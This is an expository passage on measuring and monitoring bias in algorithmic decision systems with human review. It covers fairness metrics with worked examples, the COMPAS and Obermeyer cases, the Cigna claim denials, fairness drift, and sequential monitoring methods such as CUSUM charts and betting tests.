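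Insurers have a financial reason to build such a system. A proper review could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims than to contest them. Requiring a doctor to review denials had therefore protected patients by making denials expensive, but it stopped doing so once a denial took about a second. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to reject 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. It also estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, said the system was meant to speed up payment of routine claims, and disputed that doctors denied claims without examining them.

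If the records and the former employees are right, the doctors' approval was a formality. The case shows how bias could have passed through that approval unchanged, though it provides no evidence that the denials were biased, because nobody published a breakdown by race, sex or age. Former Cigna doctors said that the claims they received did not list race or gender, so if the list had excluded a test that mainly women need, a doctor approving a batch of 50 could not have noticed the bias. The records also do not establish how many of the denials were wrong. A congressional letter inferred a high error rate from a different process, Cigna's denials of requests for approval before treatment. ProPublica reported that about 80% of those denials did not stand.

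### Replies to the critics

Defenders of human approval can answer that these reviewers were poorly placed to catch mistakes. Cigna's doctors had no files and received monthly scorecards on how many cases they had cleared. The Dutch civil servants did not know why they were looking at a particular family. The hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn which of their exceptions had been mistakes. On this view, the reviewers failed because of bad working conditions, and an employer that gave them time, evidence and feedback might get much better results. Hoffman and colleagues suggest feedback, or pay tied more closely to performance, as alternatives to restricting managers' discretion.

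Green accepts that better design could help, for example by having reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice, and he leaves open how much it could help. But an organisation that adopts a model to save labour has little reason to pay for careful review. If approval depends on good conditions to work, a rule that requires approval but not those conditions will often produce the kind of review that Cigna's former doctors described.

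The economists' remedy is also incomplete. US employment law forbids employers to adjust test scores, or use different cut-offs, by race or sex, so a vendor that finds a gap between groups cannot close it by giving one group extra points. A corrected model cannot account for a fact that nobody recorded, such as the late payroll file in the earlier example, and if the agency has forbidden overrides, a caseworker who knows the fact cannot act on it. Hoffman and colleagues caution that private knowledge may be more useful in skilled and complex jobs than in the routine work they studied, and that some managers in their data may have had good reasons for their exceptions. They mention limiting the number of exceptions as a compromise. A manager could still act on her best information, but she would have to choose the cases in which she trusts it most.

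## How to measure a disparity, and which disparities count as unfair

Correcting the model and improving human review both require a way to tell when recommendations are biased. Researchers have proposed many measures, and a model can pass some of them while failing others. The simplest compare how often each group receives the favourable recommendation. Others also use what happened afterwards, such as whether the people an employer hired did well.

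### The measures on one example

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. A model gives each applicant a score of 0.8 or 0.2, its estimate of the probability that the applicant would do well, and recommends everyone who scores 0.8. Suppose also that the employer knows how all 200 would perform. No real employer knows this, but the assumption lets us calculate every measure.

| | Men | Women |
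|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants with relevant experience | 70 | 50 |
| Recommended (score 0.8) | 60 | 40 |
| Recommended, with relevant experience | 56 | 36 |
| Recommended, would do well | 48 | 32 |
| Not recommended (score 0.2) | 40 | 60 |
| Not recommended, would do well | 8 | 12 |

In total, 56 of the men and 44 of the women would do well. Statisticians call these shares, 56% and 44%, the groups' base rates.

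| Measure | Formula | Men | Women | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | recommended ÷ applicants | 60% | 40% | unequal |
| Impact ratio | selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate | 1.00 | 0.67 | below 0.8 |
| Difference in rates | one selection rate − the other | | | 20 points |
| Parity among comparable candidates | recommended with experience ÷ all with experience | 80% | 72% | ratio of 0.90 |
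| True positive rate | recommended who would do well ÷ all who would do well | 86% | 73% | unequal |
| False positive rate | recommended who would not do well ÷ all who would not do well | 27% | 14% | unequal |
| Calibration at 0.8 | those scoring 0.8 who would do well ÷ all scoring 0.8 | 80% | 80% | equal |
| Calibration at 0.2 | those scoring 0.2 who would do well ÷ all scoring 0.2 | 20% | 20% | equal |

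The impact ratio and the difference in rates use the same two numbers, but a disparity can look large by one measure and small by the other. If the model recommended 3% of men and 2% of women, the ratio would still be 0.67, but the difference would be only one percentage point. The ratio also depends on which result counts as favourable. In the earlier benefits example, a model flagged 20% of non-Dutch applicants for investigation and 10% of Dutch applicants, which is twice the rate. If the agency instead compares the shares not flagged, 80% and 90%, the impact ratio is 0.89 and passes the four-fifths rule. When a penalty is rare, comparing how often each group receives it is more informative.

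A gap can also arise by chance. Bommasani and colleagues, who studied the hiring vendor pymetrics, count a position as showing adverse impact only if the impact ratio is below 0.8 and the gap passes a significance test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the model treated the groups alike, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. In the example, z is 2.83. With ten men and ten women and the same selection rates, z would be 0.89, too small to rule out chance.

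Parity among comparable candidates compares only people who meet some standard. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) uses a measure of this kind to study gender gaps among qualified candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. In the example above, limiting the comparison to applicants with relevant experience raises the ratio from 0.67 to 0.90, because more of the men have that experience. Whether the higher ratio is a fair basis for judging the model depends on whether the job needs the experience. If a newcomer could learn the work in a week, favouring experienced applicants would disadvantage women for no good reason, and this measure would hide the problem.

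The true positive rate is the share of good candidates the model recommends. Among candidates who would do well, the model recommends 86% of the men and 73% of the women. The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable candidates it recommends. This rate is also higher for men, so both kinds of error favour men. In criminal justice, "positive" usually means high risk, so a false positive is a defendant whom the model labels high risk but who would not have reoffended. A group with a higher false positive rate is then worse off.

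A score is calibrated if it means the same thing for every group. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, consider calibration desirable but show that a lender could use calibrated scores and still discriminate. A bank might score loan applicants only by postcode, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white applicants from the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated. But if most Black applicants live in postcodes with high default rates, the bank can reject most of them, including many who would have repaid. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods.

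A model can also be miscalibrated because its designers left out a protected trait. In an expanded version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) studied defendants in Broward County, Florida, scored by COMPAS, the commercial risk tool at issue in the *Loomis* case. Among defendants who scored seven, about 65% of the men reoffended but only about 55% of the women. A judge who treated all defendants with that score alike would therefore hold women to a stricter standard.

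### Why a model cannot satisfy every measure

The model in the example is perfectly calibrated, yet its error rates are unequal because the groups have different base rates. Let p now stand for a group's base rate, TPR for its true positive rate, FPR for its false positive rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of recommended people who would do well.

Out of every 100 applicants in a group, the model correctly recommends 100 × p × TPR. These people make up a share PPV of everyone it recommends, so the number it recommends wrongly is 100 × p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the 100 × (1 − p) applicants who would not do well gives the false positive rate:

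FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false positive rate is 0.56/0.44 × 0.25 × 0.857, or 27%, for men and 0.44/0.56 × 0.25 × 0.727, or 14%, for women. Two groups with the same PPV but different base rates cannot have both the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate unless the model never makes a wrong recommendation.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the label was equally accurate for both groups because similar shares of Black and white defendants with the label reoffended. Both claims were correct. In the records of 6,150 defendants that Chouldechova examined,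 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With base rates that far apart, a label equally accurate for both groups had to produce unequal error rates.

The choice of measure has practical consequences. Chouldechova considers a court that gives high-risk defendants a heavy penalty and everyone else a light one. Among people who would not reoffend, the average penalties of two groups differ by the gap in their false positive rates times the difference between the heavy and light penalties. If the false positive rates were 40% and 20%, and a high-risk label added 12 months, people in the first group who would not reoffend would serve 2.4 months more on average than those in the second.

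Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, the average score of people who would do well is the same in both groups, and so is the average score of people who would not. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

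A short calculation shows why. For a group with base rate p, let y be the average score of people who would do well, and x the average score of people who would not. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate, so p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, or (1 − p)·x = p·(1 − y). If x and y are the same in two groups with different values of p, the equation can hold for both only when x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also proved an approximate version. If a score nearly meets all three conditions, either the groups have nearly equal base rates or the predictions are nearly perfect.

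The employer in the example could equalise the true positive rates anyway. It would have to recommend about 29 more women from among those who scored 0.2. The true positive rate for women would rise to 86%, but their false positive rate would rise from 14% to more than 50%, and the share of recommended women who would do well would fall from 80% to about 55%. A recruiter who noticed this might trust recommendations of women less.

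The conflict between calibration and equal error rates applies to human predictions as well as a model's, so a human reviewer cannot avoid it. If she overrides a calibrated model to equalise error rates, her decisions will look fairer by that measure but less fair by calibration.

### How pooling hides a disparity

A vendor that supplies many employers, or an employer that fills many jobs, can combine all its recommendations and calculate a single impact ratio. The result may say more about who applied for which job than about how the model treated them. Suppose a model screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job:

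| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 560 of 800 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 40 of 200 (20%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 0.50 |
| Both combined | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 460 of 1,000 (46%) | 1.30 |

For the finance job, the model recommends Black applicants half as often as white applicants. In the combined figures, the model appears to favour Black applicants because most of them applied for the warehouse job, where it recommends most people of either race. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

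Bommasani and colleagues give a starker example. If a model recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, its combined recommendation rates for men and women could still match. They argue that auditors should therefore test each position separately, because the US guidelines were written to identify discrimination by a single employer in a particular job. A later section describes a real case in which combined figures hid such gaps.

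Combining groups can hide disparities in the same way as combining jobs. Suppose 100 Black men, 100 Black women, 100 white men and 100 white women apply, and the model recommends 60 of the Black men, 40 of the Black women, 40 of the white men and 60 of the white women. The selection rate is 50% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants. A deployer that checked race and sex separately would find no gap, although the model recommends Black women a third less often than Black men or white women.

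Splitting the data leaves fewer people in each comparison and produces more false alarms. An employer that tests 100 positions in which the model treats both groups alike should expect about five to show a statistically significant gap. To address these problems, Bommasani and colleagues leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported their race and use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which makes the test stricter so that on average no more than 5% of the positions it flags are false alarms. The correction also causes some real disparities to go unflagged, so a regulator deciding where to investigate might reasonably prefer the longer, uncorrected list.

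### Separating the model's disparity from the reviewer's

A deployer that records both the model's advice and the final decision can measure what each contributes. For each group, let r be the share of cases that the model recommends, a the share of those that the reviewer approves, and o the share of the remaining cases that she rescues by overriding the model. Then:

final rate = r·a + (1 − r)·o

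Suppose the model recommends 50% of group A and 35% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.70. In both groups, reviewers approve 95% of the recommended applicants and 5% of the others. Group A's final approval rate is 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.05, or 50%. Group B's is 0.35 × 0.95 + 0.65 × 0.05, or 36.5%. The reviewers override the model in 5% of cases, but the ratio rises only from 0.70 to 0.73.

The reviewers could equalize the final rates by accepting about 26% of the group B applicants the model turned down, five times the rate for group A. They could also approve only 68% of the recommended applicants from group A, which would close the gap without helping anyone in group B.

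If reviewers use the same a and o for both groups, the gap between the final rates equals the gap between the model's rates multiplied by (a − o). Here that is 15 points × 0.90, or 13.5 points. The gap disappears only when a equals o, meaning reviewers are as likely to accept an applicant the model rejected as one it recommended, so the recommendations don't affect the result. If a reviewer never sees the rejected applicants, o is zero, which is why the recruiter in the earlier example who invited one in ten left the impact ratio unchanged.

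Reviewers can also widen a gap. Suppose they approve 95% of the recommended applicants from group A but only 85% of those from group B, and still approve 5% of the applicants in each group whom the model did not recommend. Group B's final rate falls to 33%, which is 17 points below group A's. The deployer can divide up this gap by recalculating group B's final rate as if reviewers had approved 95% of its recommended applicants too. That rate is 36.5%, so 13.5 points of the gap come from the model's recommendations and 3.5 points from the reviewers' different approval rates.

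The recommended applicants in the two groups may have differed in ways that matter for the job, so this 3.5-point difference does not prove that reviewers were biased. A high approval rate also does not prove that reviewers followed the model, because they might have picked the same people without it. To find out how much the advice changed their decisions, researchers need to see what reviewers do without it. Recruiters at Jobindex can use or skip a list of recommended candidates, so Kaya and Bogers could measure gender gaps separately in the model's lists, in the choices of recruiters who skipped them, and in the choices of recruiters who used them.

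### The case that unequal rates are not unfair

The conflict between measures matters less if some of them are poor measures of fairness. Corbett-Davies, Goel and their co-authors argue that selection rates and error rates are poor measures. They think a decision is usually fair if it applies the same standard to everyone, using the most accurate estimate of each person's risk.

Their main example in the 2023 version is diabetes screening. A blood test takes time and causes some discomfort, but early treatment is valuable. If the benefit of treatment is 50 times the burden of the test, it makes sense to test anyone whose risk is above one in 50, or 2%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues applied a recommended threshold of 1.5% to survey data on about 15,000 US adults and found that doctors should screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Among people without diabetes, 79% of Asian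 Americans and 67% of white Americans would be screened, so the false positive rates were unequal too.

Doctors could screen 75% of each group by raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for white Americans. They would then miss some Asian Americans who would benefit from a test, and test some white Americans who would be better off without one.

The rates differ because the groups' risks are distributed differently. About 11% of Asian Americans in the data have diabetes, compared with 9% of white Americans, and a larger share of Asian Americans are above any given threshold. Two groups face the same standard if the decision-maker treats people at the margin, close to the cut-off, the same way in both groups. A false positive rate also counts people far from the cut-off, so it can differ between groups that face the same standard. Economists call this the problem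 of inframarginality.

For the same reason, a false positive rate can fall while a group's treatment gets worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors begin to charge many more Black people with minor drug offences. Suppose a court had been jailing 30 of 100 Black defendants who would not have reoffended. If the new policy brings in another 100 defendants who would not reoffend and the court releases them all, the false positive rate falls from 30% to 15%. The decisions seem fairer, although the same 30 people are in jail and 100 more have faced charges.

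Making predictions worse can also equalize error rates. In the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and Goel merged high-risk and low-risk Black defendants into larger and larger groups and gave everyone in a group the group's average score. The false positive rates of Black and white defendants became equal only when the scores for Black defendants were barely better than chance. A court using those scores would have jailed Black defendants who were, in the paper's phrase, "simply unlucky" rather than the riskiest.

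Equal selection rates can work against the group that needs the service most. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, applied a lung cancer risk model to people in a large screening trial. At the recommended risk threshold of 2%, doctors would screen 74% of Black people and 62% of white people. To lower the Black rate to 62%, they would have to raise the threshold for Black people to about 2.6%, even though Black men have the highest lung cancer rates of any group of men in the United States.

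This is a strong argument against treating an unequal rate as proof of discrimination, but a weaker defence of unequal rates in hiring or lending. A patient with a very low risk of diabetes is better off without the test, but a job applicant with a low score still wants the job. Jobs are also limited, so choosing one applicant means turning away another. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that limited places create conflicts of interest. They would have policymakers state what they want, such as a more diverse workforce, and design the decision rule to achieve it, instead of requiring a particular rate to be equal.

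### When the outcome carries past discrimination

The argument for a single standard also depends on an accurate measure of what matters. A model learns to predict an outcome its designers choose, called the label. If past discrimination has distorted the label, a model can apply the same cut-off to everyone, pass a calibration test, and still treat one group worse.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found this in a commercial model that hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care, such as more appointments and help from specialist nurses. They examined the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who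 considered whether to enrol them.

The model did not use race, and it was well calibrated for the outcome it predicted, the cost of a patient's care. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic identification, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

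This happened because hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 less per year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several explanations, including poorer access to care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Because of this gap, even accurate predictions of cost underestimated Black patients' need for care relative to white patients'.

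To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This test compares people at the margin, as Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend, but uses illness instead of cost as the outcome. The two sides therefore disagree less than they may seem to. Coots and colleagues, who reject equal selection rates as a goal, cite this study as a clear case of bias and say designers can sometimes prevent such bias by choosing a better label.

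The researchers also trained new models on the same hospital's data. When a model predicted cost, 14.1% of the patients in its highest-risk group were Black. When it predicted the number of active chronic conditions, 26.7% were. The second model was worse at finding expensive patients, but it still performed reasonably well: the patients in its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first model. In an employment case, a plaintiff could compare labels this way to look for an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

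Human approval did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random among those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors redressed a small part of the bias, but this difference could easily be due to chance, so the doctors may have corrected none of it. Choosing the sickest patients at each score, according to the model that predicted chronic conditions, would have raised the Black share to 26.9%. Doctors had information from the patients' medical records, but administrative rules also affected who could enrol, so the doctors were not responsible for the whole result.

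In this case the hospital's records contained a better measure of health, but courts and employers often don't have a better measure to use. Police may arrest Black people more often than white people who commit the same minor offence, and a court that has only arrest data cannot easily tell how much of a difference in base rates comes from policing. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less affected by this problem, but they say there is no easy solution.

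An employer has the same difficulty if it judges success by supervisors' ratings. Suppose the figures for good performance in the first example come from such ratings, and supervisors underrate women. If 12 of the women with poor ratings would in fact do well, then 56 women are good candidates, the same number as men. The base rates are then equal and cannot explain the model's lower selection rate for women, but the model would still appear perfectly calibrated in the employer's records.

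Inputs can reflect past discrimination too, even if they look like measures of merit. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tested this on US census data, using high income as a stand-in for a successful job application. He replaced each person's sex, race and age with those of the favoured group and recalculated the score. Correcting the decisions that changed as a result raised the impact ratio substantially, but it stayed below 0.8 because the "merit" inputs of education, weekly hours and type of employer also differed between groups. This leaves open whether the remaining gap is justified, since long hours may reflect how much someone can contribute or whether they have children to look after.

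A deployer should therefore treat an unequal selection rate as a reason to investigate. It can then check whether the gap remains among comparable candidates, whether the standard that makes them comparable is necessary for the job, and whether the model is calibrated for more than one outcome. It should choose these measures before it sees the results, because a deployer that can change measures from month to month can usually find one that the model passes. In the first example, a vendor could truthfully report perfect calibration and a ratio of 0.90 among experienced applicants, while a critic could truthfully report an impact ratio of 0.67.

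## Detecting a disparity that appears or grows over time

An impact ratio or error rate describes a system during one period, so to detect a disparity that has appeared or grown, a deployer has to calculate the same measure repeatedly and decide which changes are too large to be due to chance. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "fairness drift" in *Emerging algorithmic bias* for a change in a deployed system's disparities over time. Fairness drift can happen even if the model doesn't change.

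### A monitoring pipeline

An employer that screens applicants with a model could monitor it in five steps:

1. It logs each case as it happens, keeping the records listed earlier, from the model version to the reviewer's action. It saves the recommendation before the reviewer acts, so that the final decision cannot overwrite it.
2. It calculates the measures it has chosen for each window of time, such as a month. It does this separately for the recommendations and the final decisions, because either can change alone.
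3. It tests whether the gap between groups is larger than chance would explain.
4. If the result passes a limit that the employer set in advance, the software sends an alarm to a named person who has the power to pause the model.
5. That person investigates.

A shorter monitoring window detects a new disparity sooner but produces more false alarms. Suppose men and women have had equal selection rates for years, and on 1 July the women's rate drops by 10 percentage points. If application numbers are steady, the gap at the end of July is less than one point in a 12-month average but about 10 points in July's figures alone. But if only 100 men and 100 women apply each month, a gap that large would appear by chance in about one month in six, even with a fair model.

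### Why a disparity changes when the model does not

The simplest cause is a change in who applies. Suppose a model recommends 80% of the applicants who would do well and 20% of those who would not, regardless of sex. If half of the men and half of the women would do well, it recommends 50% of each. The employer then advertises on a site popular with women who are new to the field, and the share of female applicants who would do well falls to 30%. The model now recommends 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20%, or 38%, of women, and the impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.76. The model's true and false positive rates are still 80% and 20% for both sexes, so an employer that monitored only error rates would see no change.

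*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves the general result. If only the share of people with a good outcome changes, equal error rates stay equal, but equal selection rates may not. The proof requires that, within each group, the model's inputs follow the same distribution as before, both for people who would do well and for people who would not. An employer that starts to attract a different kind of candidate may break this condition, and then the error rates can drift too.

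Changing the cut-off can also widen a disparity, even if every applicant's score stays the same. If 60% of men and 50% of women score above 0.5, the impact ratio at that cut-off is 0.83. If 30% of men and 20% of women score above 0.6, raising the cut-off to 0.6 lowers the ratio to 0.67.

Reviewers' habits also change. If a new manager tells them to reject anyone with a gap in employment, they may start rejecting a larger share of the recommended women than of the recommended men. The final selection rates for women and men then diverge, even though the model still recommends both at equal rates.

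### Measured examples of drift

Davis and colleagues measured drift in models that predict whether a patient will die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of an operation. They trained the models on 2013 records from US veterans' hospitals and tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023, on about 1.57 million operations. They built the models for research, basing them on a widely used risk calculator, so the study shows how the performance of such models changes over time but not how surgeons would have used the predictions.

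All three models started out more accurate for women than for men, and the gap grew. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and white patients, but faster for Black patients.

Davis and colleagues also tested the usual remedy of updating a model when its overall performance declines. Updating returned the readmission model's accuracy gap between women and men to near its original size. Updating also made the pneumonia model more accurate for both Black and white patients, but it did not close the gap that had opened between them.

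Updating one pneumonia model left a larger calibration gap between men and women than not updating it would have. Without updates, the model's calibration got worse for men and stayed stable for women, which narrowed the gap. Updating mostly repaired the predictions for men, who made up 91% of the patients. A deployer should therefore track each group's figures as well as the difference between them, because a gap can shrink when the better-served group starts to do worse.

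A disparity can change even when a system's outputs stay fixed. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studied Cook County, Illinois, which values homes for property tax and reassesses each part of the county every three years. Its assessments tended to be too high for cheap homes relative to expensive ones. In the southern suburbs in 2017, a home that sold for twice as much as another had an assessed value that was, on average, about 27% lower as a share of its price. That figure shrank to about 23% before the county changed any assessments, because prices were rising fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods.

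The county later introduced a machine-learning model. It removed about half of the disparity between cheap and expensive homes in Chicago in 2021, but had no detectable effect in the southern suburbs in 2023. Rising prices had already corrected part of the disparity in those suburbs. Prices then stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had risen fastest, which left the model's new values too high. Someone who evaluated only one of these areas could easily have mistaken the housing market's effects for the model's.

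Liu argues that auditors should schedule audits according to market movements instead of the calendar. New York City requires an annual bias audit of hiring tools. The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment only when a system itself changes substantially. The Act also requires providers to collect performance data throughout a system's life but does not specify which results should prompt a review.

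### Why frequent testing causes false alarms

Frequent testing can catch drift earlier, but it also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose an employer compares men's and women's selection rates every month, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the model treats both groups alike and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If the employer also runs monthly tests for race and age, and all 36 results are independent, the chance is 84%.

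The employer could instead retest all the data it has collected so far. The false-alarm rate then rises more slowly, but it still rises with every test, and an employer that never stopped testing would eventually get a false alarm.

In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) repeatedly ran an ordinary test on credit and census data. Without correcting for the repetition, they got far more false alarms than the test's stated rate. They also tried halving the permitted false-alarm rate with each test, starting at 2.5%. This keeps the sum of the rates below 5%, but by the twelfth test the permitted rate is about 0.001%, so only a very large gap would trigger an alarm.

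### Control charts

Factories have long had the same problem, since a machine can slip out of adjustment at any time and engineers check it constantly. Their solution, the control chart, has since spread to medicine and machine learning, according to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025). One common type, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, adds up small deviations until they become too large to ignore:

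Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + mₜ − μ − k)

A deployer can monitor a disparity with a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. Each month, the chart adds mₜ − μ − k to a running sum S, where mₜ is the gap in month t, μ is the normal gap, and k is the extra gap the deployer will tolerate as noise. S resets to zero whenever it would fall below zero, and the chart sounds an alarm when S passes a threshold h.

Suppose the normal gap is 2 points, the allowance is 2 and the threshold is 8. If the gap rises to 7 points and stays there, each month adds 7 − 2 − 2 = 3 points to the sum, which reaches 9 in the third month and triggers the alarm. If the gap reaches 9 points for one month and then returns to 2, the sum rises to 5, then falls by 2 a month to zero without triggering an alarm.

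*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (Kundu, Doo and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of chart to models that read mammograms. The paper simulated a change in the mix of patients halfway through a series of scans, and reports that the chart quickly detected the resulting falls in performance.

Engineers judge a chart by its average run length, the number of windows that pass before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real shift. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, measured both on simulated patients. They tracked the gap in error rates between patients with commercial insurance and those who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes. Each window contained 1,200 patients. In each of 48 runs, they made the gap widen at a known time. They set the alarm threshold at 4,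 6 or 8 times the normal variation in the gap, measured in standard deviations:

| Threshold | Shifts detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Average run before a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 10 windows |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 21 windows |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 52 windows |

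The stricter thresholds prevented most false alarms but missed a few more shifts and took longer to detect the rest. A delay of 2.5 windows means the model scored about 3,000 more patients before anyone knew of the problem.

Roy and colleagues generated three simulated populations. At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one population, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another, whose figures were noisier from the start. A threshold that works for one population may therefore work poorly for another. If the same is true of real data, a vendor that ships one default threshold to all its clients will give some of them frequent false alarms and miss real shifts for others.

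### The betting test

A control chart's false-alarm rate depends on how well someone has tuned it to past data. An anytime-valid test has a proven limit on false alarms, even if the deployer checks the result after every new case. Chugg and colleagues built such a test around an imaginary gambler.

The gambler doubts that the model is fair, and she starts with $1. In each round she takes one applicant from group A and one from group B, and bets on the difference between the model's two recommendations. Write A = 1 if the model recommends the first applicant and A = 0 if it does not, and define B in the same way for the second. Her wealth is then multiplied by:

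1 + λ·(A − B)

She must choose the size of her bet, λ, before she sees the pair. With λ = 0.2, she gains 20% if the model recommends only the applicant from group A and loses 20% if it recommends only the one from group B. If it recommends both or neither, her wealth does not change. The alarm sounds when her wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm rate the deployer will accept, so a rate of 5% sets the threshold at $20.

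This limit holds because nobody can expect to profit from a fair bet. If the model recommends both groups at the same rate, a gain and a loss of the same size are equally likely, so her expected wealth stays at $1. Suppose she plans to stop as soon as she has $20. Her wealth cannot fall below zero, so if she had more than a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20, her expected wealth would be more than $1, which is impossible. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long she plays. This result is called Ville's inequality.

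Now suppose the model recommends 50% of group A and 40% of group B, which puts the impact ratio exactly on the four-fifths line. In 100 pairs, the gambler can expect to win 30, lose 20 and break even on 50. Because her gains and losses compound, her best bet is the one that maximises the average growth in the logarithm of her wealth:

0.3 × ln(1 + λ) + 0.2 × ln(1 − λ)

Average growth is highest at λ = 0.2, where it is about 0.010 per pair. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so she reaches $20 after roughly 300 pairs. If she bet more, at λ = 0.5, average growth would be negative and she would go broke in the long run, even though she is right about the model.

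An ordinary test planned for a single date needs about 390 people from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the same gap. The gambler needs 300 pairs on average, but the number varies a lot, and she needs about 440 pairs for an 80% chance of an alarm. The ordinary test therefore needs slightly fewer people if the employer guesses the size of the gap correctly and looks only once. The betting test is more useful when the employer does not know how large a gap will be or when it will appear. If the rates were 50% and 30%, the best bet would reach $20 after about 73 pairs, when an employer that had planned to test 390 people per group would not yet have run its test.

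In practice, nobody knows the best bet in advance. Chugg and colleagues start λ at zero and adjust it after each pair, keeping it between −0.5 and 0.5, so that the gambler learns which group the model favours and by how much. The test therefore needs more pairs than in the ideal calculation, which assumes the best bet is already known.

Adjusting the bet also helps when a fair model becomes unfair. If both groups had a selection rate of 50%, a gambler who always bet 0.2 would typically have about 5 cents left after 300 pairs. If the 10-point gap then appeared, she would need about 600 more pairs to reach $20. Chugg and colleagues prove that with their adjustable bets, the average detection delay after drift begins is of the same order as for a model that was unfair from the start. Their proof assumes that the gap lasts, and the test may miss one that closes within a few weeks.

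### How group size limits detection

A test can learn only as fast as members of the smaller group arrive. This table shows the average time to an alarm if the gambler makes the best fixed bet from the moment the gap appears:

| New cases a month from the smaller group | Rates of 50% and 40% (about 300 pairs) | Rates of 50% and 45% (about 1,200 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 months | 1 year |
| 20 | 15 months | 5 years |
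| 5 | 5 years | 20 years |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed to detect it. When more people arrive from one group than from the other, Chugg and colleagues' test uses the larger group's average result instead of a single case. This removes some of the noise and can reduce the number of people needed from the smaller group, by about half at best.

Many deployers have too few cases. In the pymetrics hiring data, an average position drew roughly 960 applications from people with a recorded race. A group that submitted one in ten of those applications would supply about 96 usable cases, less than a third of the 300 in the example. Combining positions would provide more data but could hide or reverse a gap, as in the earlier warehouse and finance example. Even with more than a million operations, Davis and colleagues could compare only Black and white patients by race,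 because dividing the data into quarters left too few patients in other groups.

The betting test tests for any gap, so with enough data it will flag a difference too small to matter. A regulator may prefer to test whether the gap exceeds some tolerance. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) simulated an outside auditor who could query a model up to 4,000 times and had to decide whether men's and women's selection rates differed by more than 5 percentage points. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

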